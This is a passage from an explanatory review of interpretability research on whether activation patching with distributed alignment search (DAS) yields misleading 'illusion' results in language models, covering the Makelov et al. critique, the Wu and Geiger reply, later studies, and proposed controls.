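| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying the whole hidden layer slightly helped the model, but copying one direction within it removed almost half of the model's preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the copy included only the part of the direction that the block's output weights transmit. This is what we'd expect if the direction combined a disconnected part with a dormant one.

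They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem. They also found a direction there without training on the model's answers, by calculating what would most change the later heads' attention. Patching it shifted the preference by 111.5%, which supports the claim that the model carries the signal in the residual stream.

### The reply

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by the developers of DAS, disputes both the test and the word "illusion". It applies the test to the third unit of the small network, which clearly carries the signal. The output weights can read only the part $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ of this unit's direction. Patching with that part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8, not to 5, so the test seems to reject the right answer.

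This result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. The test Makelov and colleagues describe patches along the subspace the vector spans, which means rescaling the vector to length 1. Rescaling closes the gap that Wu and colleagues expected it to widen, because the output becomes 5. The misleading direction also gives 5, since the part of it that the output weights can read lies along the same line. With only one output, the test can't distinguish the two directions. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the output weights can read up to 768 dimensions of the hidden layer.

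Makelov and colleagues also accept that the labels in the small network are artificial. Rotating its hidden units makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal, and the other two become disconnected and dormant. They argue that any such rotation in GPT-2 would mix activity from different parts of the model.

Wu and colleagues object to the GPT-2 result because patching the hidden-layer direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. However, a large shift in preference can leave behaviour unchanged. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the shift is about 50%, but the model still prefers that name. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism that a model often combines several signals, so three components with shifts this large would be enough to change the answer. Both points are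 reasonable, but patching the whole layer had no helpful effect, so the 46.7% shift still needs an explanation.

The reply is most convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. With so many adjustable numbers and only one example, DAS can almost always find a direction that works. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others, as Feucht and colleagues later did.

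They also argue that networks normally have activity in directions that later layers can't read, and that a patch that exploits this activity reveals something true about the network's geometry. The disagreement is partly about what researchers want to know. Such a patch shows what the network could do with unusual activity, but a claim that two tasks share a subspace is about what the network does with ordinary prompts.

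### How often patches mislead

Later researchers have mostly studied how common the problem is. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common interventions, including DAS, shift activity away from what the network normally produces. Copying a single coordinate can do this. If normal activity fills a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues call such a change harmless if it doesn't affect later layers and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use.

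Telling these apart is hard because researchers don't know a real network's pathways in advance. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added known pathways to four language models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to unusual activity. The researchers could switch them off to check whether a successful patch had depended on them.

In one task, the model had to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly from the added pathways. This shows that DAS will use such pathways if they exist, but Liu and Chen designed them to have strong effects, so the result doesn't show how common such pathways are in ordinary models.

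In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on individual neurons leaving their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, when the researchers prevented DAS from using the main directions of activity, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement relied on unusual activity in later layers. These rates could be too low, because the test is much less reliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

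A simpler check, whether the patched activity is close to normal, does not work. On the pronoun task, patches that succeeded by the wrong route tended to lie closer to normal activity than those that succeeded by the right one. Keeping patched activity close to normal, as Grant and colleagues propose, may therefore not be enough. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen had more success penalizing unusual activity in later layers, which cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on the added pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty didn't solve the problem when they kept DAS from using the directions that normally carry the signal.

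In GPT-2, copying the learned residual-stream direction shifted the preference by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% from copying the whole stream, which includes that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the rest has a negative effect.

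Suppose the two runs differ by $(1, 0)$, and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole difference raises the output by 1. Copying only along the direction halfway between $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ raises it by 1.207, because this also changes the second coordinate, which is the same in both runs. Copying along the perpendicular direction lowers the output by 0.207. DAS normally trains on cross-entropy, which falls as the probability of the intended answer rises, so training favours directions with an inflated effect.

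Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 locations in six small language models, and DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 locations, DAS had an effect although copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small; the median was 4% of the effect of changing the entire input. The excess largely disappeared when the researchers trained DAS to match the effect of copying the whole state instead of rewarding a larger effect.

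Researchers therefore no longer dispute that patches can be misleading. DAS often makes a location look more important than it is, but the direction it finds can still be right. It is still unclear how often DAS finds an entirely wrong mechanism in an ordinary model.

### Controls for a shared subspace

The simplest control is to copy the whole state at the same location and compare its effect with that of the learned subspace. If copying the whole state has no effect, success with a learned part of it is poor evidence that the model uses that location. For a direction in an MLP hidden layer, researchers can also patch only the component that affects the layer's output. Working in the residual stream avoids the hidden layer's large space of directions that don't affect its output, but it doesn't avoid the inflated effects.

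Copying the whole state is less useful as a reference for patches between tasks. The whole state from "6 + 8 =" might also encode that the answer should be a number, so a months prompt could produce "14" instead of "February". Copying the whole state is also less useful when researchers want to change only the starting month, because the state also encodes the number of months to add.

Testing on a new task can compensate for this. Feucht and colleagues trained each subspace on its own task, so training did not reward addition activity for producing the right month. A dormant route might change the answer, but it would be very unlikely to match each sum with the correct month by chance. The ordinary activity of the 28 neurons also counts against a dormant route. It rises and falls with the sum and writes into the subspaces, whereas a dormant direction barely varies between normal prompts.

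Feucht and colleagues could still check whether their patches depend on unusual activity in later layers. Liu and Chen test for this by keeping each later neuron within its range from normal runs with the same answer. If patching "6 + 8 =" into a months prompt still produced "February" under this restriction, abnormally high or low activity in later neurons could not explain the result. Unusual combinations of normal values still could explain it, so Liu and Chen also tried first moving the later activity back towards its normal patterns. This caught more of these cases in some models but not in others.
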